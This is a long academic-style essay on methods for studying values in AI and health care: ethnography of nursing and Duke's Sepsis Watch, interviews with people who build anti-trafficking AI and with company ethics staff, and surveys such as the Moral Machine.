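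*A Triptych of Care* (2026) describes morning bed-baths in a Greek intensive care unit, where a clean and well-groomed patient appeared to be a local sign of attentive nursing. By contrast, on a Dutch ward where nurses valued privacy, a dirty patient could be a sign that they had respected his wishes. A researcher who used cleanliness to measure the quality of nursing in both places would misjudge one of them.

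### Carola's insulin pump

In *Making things specific*, Pols (2024) applies the same approach to medical devices. She describes Carola, who has type 1 diabetes and has measured her blood sugar and injected insulin since she was eleven. If her blood sugar falls too low she can lose consciousness, and if it stays too high she risks complications in later life. She pricks her finger five times a day, works out how much insulin she needs and injects it with a pen.

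Carola used to have insulin pumps, which measured her blood sugar constantly and injected insulin when necessary. They spared her the finger pricks, but she gave them up because she found herself checking the readings too often, which made her tense. She would rather focus on her work and her clarinet. The pumps made well-regulated blood sugar the central good of her day and crowded out another good, spending much of the day without thinking about her illness.

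She also dislikes her doctor's lectures about high readings, so she times her measurements to avoid them. The doctor sees better figures than he would if she measured at random. Someone who evaluated her treatment from those records would overestimate how well it works and would not know that her timing was the reason.

Another patient might find that a pump lets her forget about diabetes. Carola's choice could also damage her health in ways that neither she nor an ethnographer can observe now. Only studies of many patients over many years can estimate that risk. Pols accepts that medicine needs such studies. She likewise says that ethics needs both "watchdog ethics", which formulates criteria for complex matters, and her own "sniffer dog ethics", which traces the values at work in a particular place. This suggests that she is among those who want to supplement principles, although Willems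 and Pols wrote in 2010 that the dominance of the four principles in health care ethics seemed to be over.

### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Pols argues in *Good relations with technology* that nurses are often key to making devices work. Sepsis Watch, an AI system at Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, is a good example. Sepsis is an abnormal reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) report in *The Human Body is a Black Box* that about one in five patients admitted to the hospital developed it, and about one in ten of those died there. Early treatment helps, but early sepsis is hard to recognise. Duke already had a simpler system of pop-up warnings, but according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a 2020 magazine article, staff got so many notifications that they had learned to ignore them.

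Sepsis Watch uses electronic health records to estimate each emergency department patient's risk of sepsis. High-risk patients appear as cards on an iPad. A nurse from the hospital's rapid response team checks the iPad and calls the patient's emergency doctor. If the doctor agrees that the patient needs treatment for sepsis, the nurse tracks the treatment on the iPad until it is complete. Nurses began doing this on 5 November 2018, according to the Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Sepsis Watch™*.

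In *Repairing Innovation* (2020), Elish and Watkins studied how Sepsis Watch became part of the hospital's work. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, also wrote the article on the human body as a black box with the team that built the system. That article describes 27 interviews and more than thirty hours of observation by an anthropologist with independent funding.

Elish and Watkins argue that a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, which somebody then has to repair. According to Royer's (2020) summary of *Repairing Innovation*, nurses at Duke now telephoned doctors about a possible diagnosis, which reversed the usual hierarchy. The nurses had not seen the patients, and the program flagged patients as at risk without showing why. Managers saw the emergency department as the main place to catch sepsis, but the emergency doctors did not consider sepsis a priority there and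 complained that the system interfered with their professional discretion.

The nurses found ways to make the calls acceptable. *Disruption and Repair*, Data & Society's page about a public discussion of the study, gives examples: nurses used what they knew of the team's schedules, asked doctors how they were to gauge their mood, and drew on their own clinical expertise. Elish and Watkins describe part of this as emotional labour, the work of managing feelings, and say that such repair work often goes unseen and undervalued.

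The next step in Pols's method would be to identify which goods this work served. The obvious one is early treatment. The nurses also protected the doctors' discretion by reporting a risk and leaving the decision to the doctor. A third good was a working relationship that would last beyond a single call. These goods could conflict, since a nurse who insisted might have got one patient treated sooner but found the doctor less willing to listen the following week. This list is inferred from what the nurses did, and they might have described it differently.

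To calculate how accurately a program predicts sepsis, researchers compare its predictions with a record of which patients had sepsis. But doctors have no single accepted definition of sepsis, and Sendak and colleagues cite a study in which experts who reviewed the same cases often disagreed. The developers had to choose a definition before they could measure accuracy, and a different choice could have changed the score.

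The figure also doesn't measure what happens after the alert. Suppose two hospitals use the same program, and in each it correctly flags 80 of 100 patients with sepsis. In the first hospital, the nurses know how to talk to the doctors, who start treatment for 72 of the 80. In the second, the doctors are tired of the nurses' calls and start treatment for 24. The program is equally accurate in both, yet three times as many patients benefit in the first. The figure also leaves out the burden of the calls on the nurses, who took on the extra responsibility.

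Accuracy still matters. If most alerts were false, a tactful nurse would only persuade doctors to treat more people who did not need it.

Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that Sepsis Watch had dramatically improved the care of patients with sepsis. According to Royer, Elish and Watkins wondered whether the alerts had caused the improvement, because the nurses' regular calls may have been enough to keep sepsis in the doctors' minds. Fieldwork can raise this possibility but is a poor way to test it. To test it, the hospital would have to compare care under Sepsis Watch with care during a period when nurses phoned about sepsis without the program's help.

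The case also bears on the principle of explicability. Sendak and colleagues argue that doctors routinely rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work, because regulation makes the tests reliable. The developers of Sepsis Watch therefore gave less weight to explaining the model than to documenting it, testing it at Duke and building relationships with staff. This is a plausible account of how trust arises in a hospital, but also a convenient one for a team that could not explain its model's predictions. It also leaves out the patient, who may want an explanation even if the doctor does not.

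### Research on nurses and AI since then

The Sepsis Watch study is dated, since it concerns a risk score from 2018. A system that explained its scores in plain sentences could greatly change nurses' phone calls with doctors. A nurse might find it easier to answer a sceptical doctor, or might sound more certain than she should.

Several 2026 studies cover similar ground with other methods. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* (2026) evaluates a program that predicts pressure ulcers, the sores that patients get from lying still. Researchers tried it on three wards of a university hospital, gave nurses a questionnaire and kept field notes. The program identified 128 of 428 patients as at risk, and nursing care plans followed in 101 of those cases. This count shows how nurses responded to the predictions, which an accuracy figure would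 not. But a care plan doesn't show whether the care was given, so an ethnographer would also want to observe whether anyone turned the patient over at night.

*Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital. About 32% tended to resist AI alerts and about 27% tended to trust them too much. Alert fatigue, or weariness from too many warnings, had the strongest association with an intention to override. The survey measured intentions, and a nurse who intends to override alerts might behave differently with a frightened patient. A researcher could address this with Pols's step of asking about specific acts, for example by sitting with a nurse after a shift to review the alerts she dismissed.

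Fieldwork in Pols's style has continued in other areas of care. For *'Why Bother?'*, van der Weele (2025) used her approach in Dutch group homes for people with profound intellectual disabilities. He and a colleague did the research between 2019 and 2022, and he spent whole days with residents and their carers. Most residents could not speak, so he could not interview them and relied heavily on what he saw.

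### Where the method breaks down

Two of van der Weele's scenes show how much depends on the observer's interpretation. In one home, a carer called Pleun did not have enough apple pie for everyone, so she mashed it together with chocolate custard, and her colleagues laughed. In another home, a carer called Wander let a resident smell his plain custard so he would know it was time to eat, then patiently fed him. Van der Weele sees a trace of doubt in Pleun's mash about whether a proper dessert matters to someone with such a severe disability, while Wander's care seems to him free of that doubt.

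He may be right, especially since a colleague of Pleun's had just joked about leaving the residents in dirty nappies. But Pleun could also have wanted everyone to get some pie, in which case the good she was pursuing was fairness. Van der Weele describes the doubt as unspoken and in a sense unspeakable, so asking Pleun could hardly have settled it.

Observers also choose what to report and how to group it. Willems and Pols wrote in 2010 that nurses used at least five repertoires for patients unwilling to wash, and cited the 2006 article, which describes four. A different number would not make the study wrong, because the repertoires are a way of sorting what Pols saw, and another researcher might have sorted the same notes differently. Pols says that researchers should state their own position and how it influenced the results. That helps readers guess at the bias, but having a second person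 sort the notes independently would be a stronger check.

What researchers find depends on the access they get. The developers of Sepsis Watch worked with the anthropologist who studied it, and a company with a failing product may be less welcoming. Sendak, in a later study of the same system, called successful integrations of machine learning into routine care "exceedingly rare", so the Duke fieldwork describes an unusual success. Researchers also tend to hear from staff more than from patients. The article by Sendak and colleagues lists clinicians, technologists and administrators among its interviewees and does not mention patients. Pols, Pasveer and Willems studied dignity at the end of life through discussions with five doctors and six nurses, and acknowledge that they did not speak to the dying people or their families.

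Observation takes a long time, so ethnographers can visit only a few places. Pols says that her findings do not generalise, and suggests that readers compare the place she studied with their own and work out which differences matter. A nurse manager interviewed for *Barriers and Facilitators to AI Implementation in Intensive Care Units in China* (2026) likewise said that software may work well at one hospital and not suit another. Comparison is useful for a hospital deciding whether to copy Duke, but less so for a regulator who needs to know how many hospitals have the problem.

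Sympathy with the people observed may be the hardest problem to correct. A researcher who spends months with nurses sees how hard they work and depends on their goodwill. Van der Weele takes care to say he is not condemning Pleun. Pols uses the incident in which a nurse dragged Bill to the shower to illustrate how difficult it is to interfere in a private matter, and reports that Bill asked the nurse to scrub harder. A patients' advocate might have started by asking whether the nurse had any right to do it. Showing the account to the staff will not correct this bias unless patients like Bill also read it and can object.

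## Interviews: how people who build and govern AI disagree about shared values

Through interviews, a researcher can learn how people in different workplaces see the same problem, which an ethnographer who spends months on one hospital ward learns little about. In a single week she can talk to a police analyst, a charity worker and a software engineer, some of whose employers would never let an observer in. But she learns only what they say about their work, and can't check it through observation as Pols does.

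To compare their answers, she needs a way to describe moral disagreements between people who profess the same values. The concepts of orders of worth and moral economies, from sociology and history, help with this.

### Orders of worth

Pols, like Helm and Gerlek, uses Boltanski and Thévenot's idea of orders of worth. *The Sociology of Critical Capacity* (Boltanski and Thévenot, 1999) begins with moments when people who are doing something together realise that it is going wrong. One of its examples is a collision between two cars. One driver's wife is ill and his boss has just humiliated him. The other driver's mother died the day before. To settle the matter without violence, they have to put these troubles aside and agree on what is relevant, such as the highway code and the state of the tyres. Anyone who makes or answers a criticism needs reasons that would still hold if a stranger joined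 the conversation.

An order of worth is a general standard that people use in such arguments to rank the importance of people and things. In *On Justification*, Boltanski and Thévenot identify six orders and use a classic author to exemplify each. The table applies them to an imaginary company meeting about whether to delay a program that ranks job applicants and test it for bias first.

| Order | Author | What counts as worthy | What someone might say at the meeting |
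|---|---|---|---|
| Civic | Rousseau | Serving everyone's common interest | Applicants have a right to equal treatment, so we should test it |
| Market | Adam Smith | Success in competition | A rival will launch next month |
| Industrial | Saint-Simon | Efficiency and reliability | Faults take longer to fix after a launch |
| Domestic | Bossuet | Tradition, trust and seniority | We gave our oldest client our word |
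| Inspiration | Augustine | Creativity | A committee will take the originality out of it |
| Fame | Hobbes | Public recognition | A newspaper story about bias would ruin our name |

People who accept the same standard can still disagree about whether somebody has met it. Two engineers who both care about reliability can count faults to help settle that kind of disagreement. People can also disagree about which standard applies. If one person in a meeting cites competition and another cites equal rights, counting faults will not help, because each standard is supposed to be valid for everyone.

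Boltanski and Thévenot tie the orders to situations, whereas sociologists have often explained differences in values by differences between social groups. The same manager may appeal to competition at work and to family loyalty at home an hour later, so a researcher who hears him talk only about revenue should not conclude that he cares about nothing else. Boltanski and Thévenot compiled their list by going back and forth between records of real disputes and classic works of political philosophy. All six writers they drew on belong to the Western canon, so the list may omit kinds of justification that people use elsewhere.

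### Moral economies

Orders of worth help analyse an argument that is under way, but they do less to explain why nobody raised a problem. To explain that, Do-Ngoc and Carmel use the idea of a moral economy, a group's shared sense of what counts as good work. The historian Lorraine Daston described it as a "web of affect-saturated values", meaning values charged with feeling. For example, an accountant may feel uneasy about an unexplained figure that a salesperson would not notice. The anthropologist Didier Fassin applied the idea to how institutions treat vulnerable people, and showed that compassion for suffering can be used to justify control as well as care.

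Profit is an obvious reason for a technology company to neglect its principles, but Do-Ngoc and Carmel wanted to know why conduct also varies among people who are strongly committed to the same cause. They chose the fight against human trafficking, which is the recruitment or movement of people to exploit them. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they interviewed 14 people who design, develop, evaluate or govern AI systems used to fight trafficking, including investigators, academics, software developers and charity staff. Each interview lasted 30 to 90 minutes. Six interviewees were professional contacts, three came from the researchers' own searches, and other interviewees recommended the remaining five. Because the field is small, Do-Ngoc and Carmel identify the interviewees only by letters.

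Trafficking is hard to observe, so developers look for signs of it in data, but many of these signs are ambiguous. Some researchers treat certain features of online escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, but the same features also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. Supposed signs of forced labour likewise appear in ordinary job advertisements for migrants. A developer who chooses a sign therefore also chooses whom to put under suspicion. Do-Ngoc and Carmel call such choices both epistemic, because they concern what one can know, and ethical.

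They found four moral economies in the interviews:

- Exposure, agency and safety. People worry that a system will expose victims to harm, and want victims to control information about themselves.
- Hidden exploitation, evidence and actionability. People worry about exploitation that nobody detects. Good work means connecting scattered data and producing leads.
- Risk, commercial interests and compliance. Good work means managing the legal, financial and reputational risks in a company's supply chain. Harm to workers receives most attention when it also threatens the company.
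- Epistemic authority, validity and representation. People worry about whether the data give a true picture of those they describe, and about who has a say in the matter.

Several interviewees drew on more than one of these four moral economies, so the four do not describe separate types of person. G, a researcher at an international organisation, worked to conceal victims' identities in published data. G also warned that a change in recorded cases shows only a change in how many people received help, not in how many were exploited by traffickers.

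### A chatbot that forgets and an investigator who searches

N works for a non-profit organisation that developed a chatbot for people who may be victims of exploitation. N assumes that someone may be using it "with an abuser looking over their shoulder", so any record that leads back to the user is a danger. The chatbot has no user accounts and does not collect IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. Sessions reset after two hours of inactivity, a button lets the user leave quickly, and contracts limit what outside companies can retain. These protections also prevent the chatbot from recognising someone who returns, so a victim may have to explain the same painful events again.

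E develops tools for investigators, using data from sources such as the dark web, online advertising and internet traffic. E sees traces as a way to find exploitation. E protects the data already collected, as European privacy law requires, but argues that when people are being exploited, "they have no right to privacy". E presumably means the exploiters. But a search of advertising data also covers victims, sex workers and people with no connection to trafficking, and E's argument does not justify taking away their privacy too.

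Both N and E can say they are protecting victims. In Boltanski and Thévenot's terms, both seem to argue within the civic order but disagree about what it requires. They could avoid some of the conflict if N deleted the chatbot's records and E looked for suspects in other data. But the conflict would be unavoidable if an investigator asked for the records of people who had come to a charity for help. G's unit refuses to share such information with law enforcement.

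Not everyone who works with the police thinks like E. K, for example, is an academic who builds tools for police and border agencies. K accepts that linking personal data helps investigators, but puts the identification of individuals in "a completely different category" of risk, and thinks human rights justify the resulting limits on investigations. Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that experience of both universities and law enforcement may have given K more than one way of seeing the problem, but this remains a guess because K is the only interviewee with that background.

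Interviewees H and I disagree about which standard applies to the platform H works on, which classifies supply chains as low, medium or high risk for the companies that buy from them. The platform serves the market order, but Interviewee I, who advises charities and other organisations, judges it by what it does for workers and doubts that it helps them much. If a company drops a supplier it suspects of using forced labour, the company's risk falls, but the workers may still be there. Interviewee I sees a similar problem at charities, where "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor."

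### Four moments at which a concern can be lost

Do-Ngoc and Carmel also trace what happens to a concern once somebody could have raised it. They distinguish four moments that can recur in any order: perception, judgement, action and materialisation (when a decision becomes part of a system or routine).

People may fail to recognise a problem at the perception stage. A looks for signs of trafficking in visa categories, travel histories, addresses and financial records. When the interviewer asked whether demographic indicators could lead to racial or national profiling, A replied, "I don't know how much more to add to that, sorry". Do-Ngoc and Carmel suggest that A's moral economy offers no established way to think about this concern. They may be right, but an investigator with doubts about profiling might prefer not to discuss them on a recording, and it is hard to tell from an interview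 which explanation is correct.

At judgement, people recognise a concern but may give priority to something else. H said "we still need to drive revenue first". B's team made the opposite kind of choice while developing a tool for surveying workers about their conditions. Frontline staff wanted to collect photographs to tell apart workers with similar names. The developers decided that photographs would put the workers at too much risk, and left them out.

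At the action stage, people may lack the means to do what they think is right. D was developing a prototype to assess the risk of forced labour at sea and wanted to spend time with the people who would use it. D's fellowship provided no resources, contacts or mandate for this, and D lost motivation. Others pass the responsibility on. L, a software engineer, believes that whoever applies a tool should question its ethics, because its creator cannot know how people will use it. E says that the courts will decide in the end, but the police may already have gone to someone's home on a false lead before a court decides who is guilty.

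A concern may influence a project at materialisation without lasting or reaching practice. K proposed a new way of assessing vulnerability, because a system that gives priority only to women and children can never rate a man as highly vulnerable. Few people adopted it. F, who builds data tools for charities, described projects that ended when staff left. E's commitment to responsible AI took the form of spot checks for bias and audits of where data came from. Such checks can show that data are reliable without anyone asking whether investigators should have collected them.

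Each kind of loss calls for a different remedy. Do-Ngoc and Carmel recommend involving affected communities when a team defines the problem, so that the team notices more. They also want teams to record who made each trade-off, whose interests came first and why. Finally, they want people to have the resources and authority to act, and someone to take responsibility for the system over time. B's decision about photographs shows why the record matters. Without it, an inspector would find no photographs in the tool but would not know that they were left out to protect workers, and a later team could easily add them as an improvement.

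All of this evidence is what people said. Do-Ngoc and Carmel did not watch anyone develop or use a system, so they cannot tell whether E handles personal data more or less carefully than E's remarks suggest. They also interviewed no survivors or exploited workers, so nobody in the study could say, as a user, whether a chatbot that forgets them feels safe or merely frustrating.

The explanation by moral economies is also somewhat circular. Do-Ngoc and Carmel identified the moral economies from interviewees' remarks, so the same remarks cannot show that moral economies caused the interviewees' views. A better test would be to classify new interviewees by professional background, predict which concerns they would miss, and then interview them.

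### Raising a concern inside a company

Ethics staff at technology companies face colleagues whose main goal is to release products. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Most worked or had worked on responsible AI at such companies, and four worked in machine learning without that focus. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or worries about privacy. Those who talked may have been unusually critical of their employers, or unusually secure.

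The ethics staff generally found their coworkers friendly and willing to help, but seldom had the authority to require changes, so they had to persuade people one at a time. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" for this reason, and describe the companies as decoupled, meaning that official policies, daily practices and results do not match.

Product launches were one obstacle. Managers set launch dates to satisfy investors, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when changes were difficult. Another obstacle was that companies rewarded what they could measure, such as revenue or monthly users. James (the names are pseudonyms) was an intern at a company that wanted people to spend more time on its platform. His team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by making it more responsible, and he never saw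 strong enough evidence of this. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships people needed to persuade their colleagues; James had three bosses in three months.

Without a formal procedure, anyone who objects takes a personal risk. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle if a problem came up around a launch, and he had no protection. Ayesha, a Black woman, said that the people most committed to the work tend to come from marginalised groups and to have experienced discrimination themselves. If she is right, the people with the least security do much of the objecting. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

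*Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (Wong, 2025) describes a case in which management overruled a clear objection. Francine, who worked on user experience at a large software company, learned with her co-workers that one of the company's clients was involved in harming migrant families at borders. She and a colleague drafted a letter against helping the client. An executive replied, in effect, that they should do their jobs, and the company hired a contractor to do the work instead. Francine had already seen the problem, made a judgement and acted on it, so more training in ethics would not have changed the outcome.

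### Which reasons colleagues accept

Ethics staff learn which arguments persuade product teams. Kate, another of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, rarely says "fairness" or "ethics" to these teams and instead tells them she is there to help them make a better product. In effect, she translates a civic argument into an industrial one. This may lead them to run a test they would otherwise skip, but an argument about product quality protects people only if mistreating them makes the product worse. A program that works well for most customers and badly for a small minority may still look like a good product.

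In *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*, Widder (2024) asks whose knowledge counts as ethics. He interviewed 75 people between early 2021 and late 2023, including developers, researchers, artists and activists on four continents. Most worked in industry. The group included 57 men, 13 women, four non-binary people and one person who did not state a gender.

Many interviewees regarded ethics as paperwork that delayed the real work of building systems. One engineer, the only woman on her team, once worked out how to complete the steps for releasing a product, and her colleagues always left those steps to her after that.

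Some engineers tried to make the work more respectable by making it look objective. One was filling in a model card, a standard document that describes a model's purpose, data and performance. It bothered him that a colleague might answer the questions differently, so his team was trying to automate the answers. Widder thinks a model card should open such questions to debate. If two engineers disagree about whom a model might harm, their managers ought to know, and automating the answers would hide the disagreement from them.

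A woman of colour who worked on a virtual reality product had less success when she argued from her own experience. The device showed her with white hands. She asked for a choice of skin colours and for controls that a person with one hand could use. She first cited research on how diversity brings customers back, then described how it felt to see white hands in place of her own. Her colleagues told her nobody had asked for these features. They made the hands grey, which avoided the subject of skin colour but didn't give her what she had asked for.

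Widder concludes that the more AI ethics relies on apparently neutral measurement for its authority, the more it marginalises lived experience. His cases show only that this can happen. He praises a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that measured how well facial recognition worked for people of different genders and skin types, which witnesses later cited before Congress. Here, measurement helped the people whom the systems served badly. Widder's own proposal allows for this, since he recommends "humble technical practices", which use numbers but make clear what the numbers cannot show.

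The virtual reality case also has a commercial explanation. Widder points out that "nobody" meant no paying user. The company might have ignored a white man's complaint about the controls for the same reason. Testing this would require comparing how the company treated similar complaints from different people, which interviews with individual workers cannot do.

In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) looked at how people who develop, market or sell AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) reason about hard cases. They interviewed 11 people for 30 minutes each, using three imaginary scenarios that became more difficult in stages. In one, an agent that assigns jobs to field workers favours those who will work overtime and irregular hours, so it gives more work to men, younger people and people without children.

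Roberts and Zarrin had expected people to weigh values such as fairness and privacy, from a list of twelve in an earlier survey, but most people rarely did. The researchers sorted the answers into three frameworks. People who used a customer-centric framework argued from law, business and the customer's freedom to choose. One software engineer asked whether anyone would blame the note-taking program OneNote if he used it to plan a robbery. People who used a design-centric framework relied on safeguards, such as having a human make the final decision. Those who used an ethics-centric framework, including a product manager who said "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," appealed to moral duties beyond the law.

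Most interviewees seemed to prefer one framework throughout. This may still fit Boltanski and Thévenot's view that people change standards from one situation to another, because the interviewees were discussing business software in a single short conversation and their situation barely changed. The mix of frameworks did vary with the scenario.

The sorting is also questionable. Roberts and Zarrin quote an engineering manager to illustrate design-centric reasoning, but elsewhere describe the same manager as consistently customer-focused. They acknowledge that some answers could fit several categories and suggest that future researchers check each other's sorting. Until someone does, the study gives stronger evidence that these professionals seldom reason from lists of values than that they fall into three groups.

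### One gap or several?

Researchers commonly describe the difference between what organisations profess and what they do as a gap between principle and practice. Ruster and Davis (2025) question this metaphor in *The Gaps that Never Were*. They note that the field has produced many toolkits, guidelines and frameworks to bridge the gap, and that the problem persists.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel object to it because it treats principles as fixed before anyone applies them. N had to work out what privacy required for someone whose abuser might see the screen, rather than starting with a complete idea of privacy and carrying it out. The University of Helsinki's *The Narrowing of Values* similarly describes how a principle narrows as people turn it into action, often without meaning to. Some narrowing is inevitable, because a team cannot do everything that fairness might require. It therefore matters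 how far outsiders who complain can reverse it.

Sceptics offer the simpler explanation that ethics costs money companies would rather spend on something else. Boltanski and Thévenot warn against explaining social life entirely by force and deceit, but they do not deny that interests matter. The evidence for the sceptics' explanation is strong in technology companies.

Most of the evidence is in Deng and colleagues' review of 161 industry studies. More than 120 papers in the review report that responsible AI is a low priority, and the review also describes understaffed teams, insecure jobs and burnout. Start-ups, which have to worry about survival, find it even harder to support this work. Companies become more willing to pay for explanations of a model's decisions when customers ask for them. Documentation improved at some companies after it became part of employees' performance reviews.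 These findings are what one would expect if incentives were the main cause.

However, 106 of the 161 studies used interviews, with an average of 27 people. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and question them about it, and only two were controlled experiments. Interviewees who work on ethics may readily blame a lack of resources, even if more resources would not have solved the problem. Most of the studies are also about older predictive systems. Deng and colleagues call for research inside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, where the pressures may be different.

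Organisations that do not seek profit also have difficulty acting on their values, so commercial incentives are not the whole explanation. In *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 experts at the BBC, a public broadcaster, and found a discernible gap between its practice and its principles of transparency and explainability. C and D, the academics in the trafficking study, also failed to involve survivors or users as they wished. A sceptic could reasonably answer that these people had incentives too, since D needed funding and charities have to please donors. But this broadens the claimed cause from profit to any shortage of money or time, which is much harder to rule out.

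Lack of knowledge is another cause. More than 120 papers in Deng and colleagues' review report that even people responsible for this work often lacked the necessary expertise. In one study, many developers applied every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what they meant, and used the ones they picked to argue that their model was fair. Training would help but costs money, so incentives probably contribute here too. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising earlier research on the gap, adds that groups within an organisation have different incentives. For example, a sales team may gain from an early launch that leaves the legal department with a lawsuit.

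Genuine disagreement about values is harder to explain by incentives. Deng and colleagues cite a comparison of Chinese and American professionals in which the Americans worried that big data would worsen racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese were more optimistic and hoped it would reduce regional income differences. Deng and colleagues treat this as a sign that the Chinese professionals were less aware of responsible AI, but regional income differences are also a question of fairness. The two groups may have been thinking about different inequalities. If so, a course on the American understanding of fairness would teach the Chinese professionals something without showing that they had been wrong. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia, so researchers have had little chance to test this reading.

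The four moments and the sceptics' explanation are compatible. Do-Ngoc and Carmel describe where a concern disappears, and incentives may be the reason at any of those moments. Siva, a director at a large technology company, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva may not have perceived the problem, and he also had good career reasons not to look for it.

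So the dispute is about what would remain if the incentives were right. One could compare teams before and after a law introduces fines for a particular harm. If money were the only obstacle, teams that took the law seriously should soon agree on what to do. But engineers asked one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% was enough, which suggests that money is not the only obstacle. They were willing to meet a target, but nobody could tell them what it should be. Regulators could set a number, but they would have to decide what fairness requires, and the engineers' willingness would not help them do that. Similarly, a fine for careless storage would give E a reason to protect personal data, which E already does, but would not settle whether E should collect the data.

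## Surveys and conversation records: measuring values at scale

Do-Ngoc and Carmel showed with 14 interviews that K and E disagree about identifying individuals, but a sample that small cannot show how many people who build tools for the police agree with K, or whether the public does. Answering those questions takes a large sample. Researchers can ask thousands of people the same questions, or analyse records of what people and AI systems write to each other. Since late 2025 they have also used AI to interview thousands of people.

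Behavioural scientists, who study judgement and choice mostly through experiments, have another reason to want numbers. Bonnefon argues in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Morality and AI* that lists of principles are often insufficient because machines need "quantitative guidance" on what to do when principles conflict. Suppose a program screens patients for a disease. If its developers lower the score at which it raises an alarm, it will catch more sick patients but also frighten more healthy ones. Any threshold they choose implies how many false alarms they will accept to avoid one missed illness. The engineers who asked whether a fairness score of 80% or 85% was enough faced the same kind of problem. Bonnefon argues that scientists have to find out what people want in these situations if machines are to act that way.

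### The Moral Machine

The best-known attempt to do this began in June 2016, when a team that included Bonnefon opened a website called the Moral Machine. As *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) describes, visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash. If it stayed on course, it would kill one group of characters, and if it swerved, it would kill another. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, with no third option.

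The scenarios varied nine factors: whether the characters were humans or pets, and passengers or pedestrians; their number, sex, age, fitness and social status; whether they were crossing legally; and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. These factors combine into millions of possible scenarios, so the team needed far more answers than an ordinary survey provides. It collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

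For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely visitors were to spare characters with one attribute than with its opposite, averaging over everything else. The difference in probability for age was 0.49, so visitors choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. Visitors most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old, and they cared much less about whether the car swerved.

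Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The clusters differ mainly in how strong people's preferences are. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Some differences also correlated with economic conditions. People in more unequal countries favoured high-status characters more, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

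Each of the three clusters is a set of countries whose averages are close together on nine measures. The clusters' names suggest moral traditions, but visitors in Japan and Saudi Arabia might have given similar answers for quite different reasons, which their clicks did not record. Visitors also chose whether to take part. Awad and colleagues admit that the samples may not represent each country's population, and more volunteers would not have fixed this.

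The forced choice also gave visitors who thought that a car should never take age into account no way to say so. They could only choose on other grounds, for example by always letting the car go straight ahead. The figure of 0.49 therefore mixes their answers with those of people who would spare the young.

These dilemmas are also remote from practice. In the scenarios, it was always certain who was a child and who would die, which Awad and colleagues call "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. They argue that society needs to agree in advance on what a car should do in a dilemma, even if dilemmas are rare. They also argue that cars have to distribute risk in less extreme situations, which is a good point, but the website did not test it. For example, a car overtaking a cyclist has to decide how much room to leave her and how close to come to a lorry on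 its other side. Both risks are small, and the car may not be able to detect whether the cyclist is a child. An engineer who knows that most people would save a child from certain death still does not know how much room the car should leave.

In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with the public's preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues do not say that governments should do whatever the majority prefers, but they conclude that a government which follows the commission will have to explain its decision and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child. They also argue that people will not buy self-driving cars if they reject the rules the cars follow. The data support these predictions about what people will accept better than they support any view of what a car ought to do.

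### Three groups and twelve values

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, chose their respondents more carefully. They surveyed a sample of 743 people matched to the US census by age, sex, race, region and income, along with 755 crowdworkers, who do small online tasks such as labelling data, and 175 AI practitioners. After they removed people who failed attention checks, the groups numbered 516, 607 and 140 respectively. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of their profession.

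Respondents first picked the five most important values for AI from a list of twelve. They then rated individual values for four imaginary systems, which diagnosed diseases, assessed loan applications, matched advertisements to viewers and recommended films. Finally, they said which value developers should put first when two conflicted. The survey briefly explained each value in plain language. In pilot studies, people had not understood "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so Jakesch and colleagues replaced them with "safety" and "social good".

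In the census-matched sample, 76% put safety among their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. The practitioners were more likely than the public to choose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness, but they rated most values as less important for the four systems. Bonnefon cites a 2025 study by Purcell and colleagues that also found that people who build AI have different moral preferences from the general population.

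Majorities in every group put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency. The public split almost evenly between fairness and performance. When Jakesch and colleagues combined the three samples, respondents favoured performance for diagnosing diseases and recommending films, but fairness for loans and advertising. So even a designer who only wanted to follow public opinion would have to weigh these two values differently for different applications.

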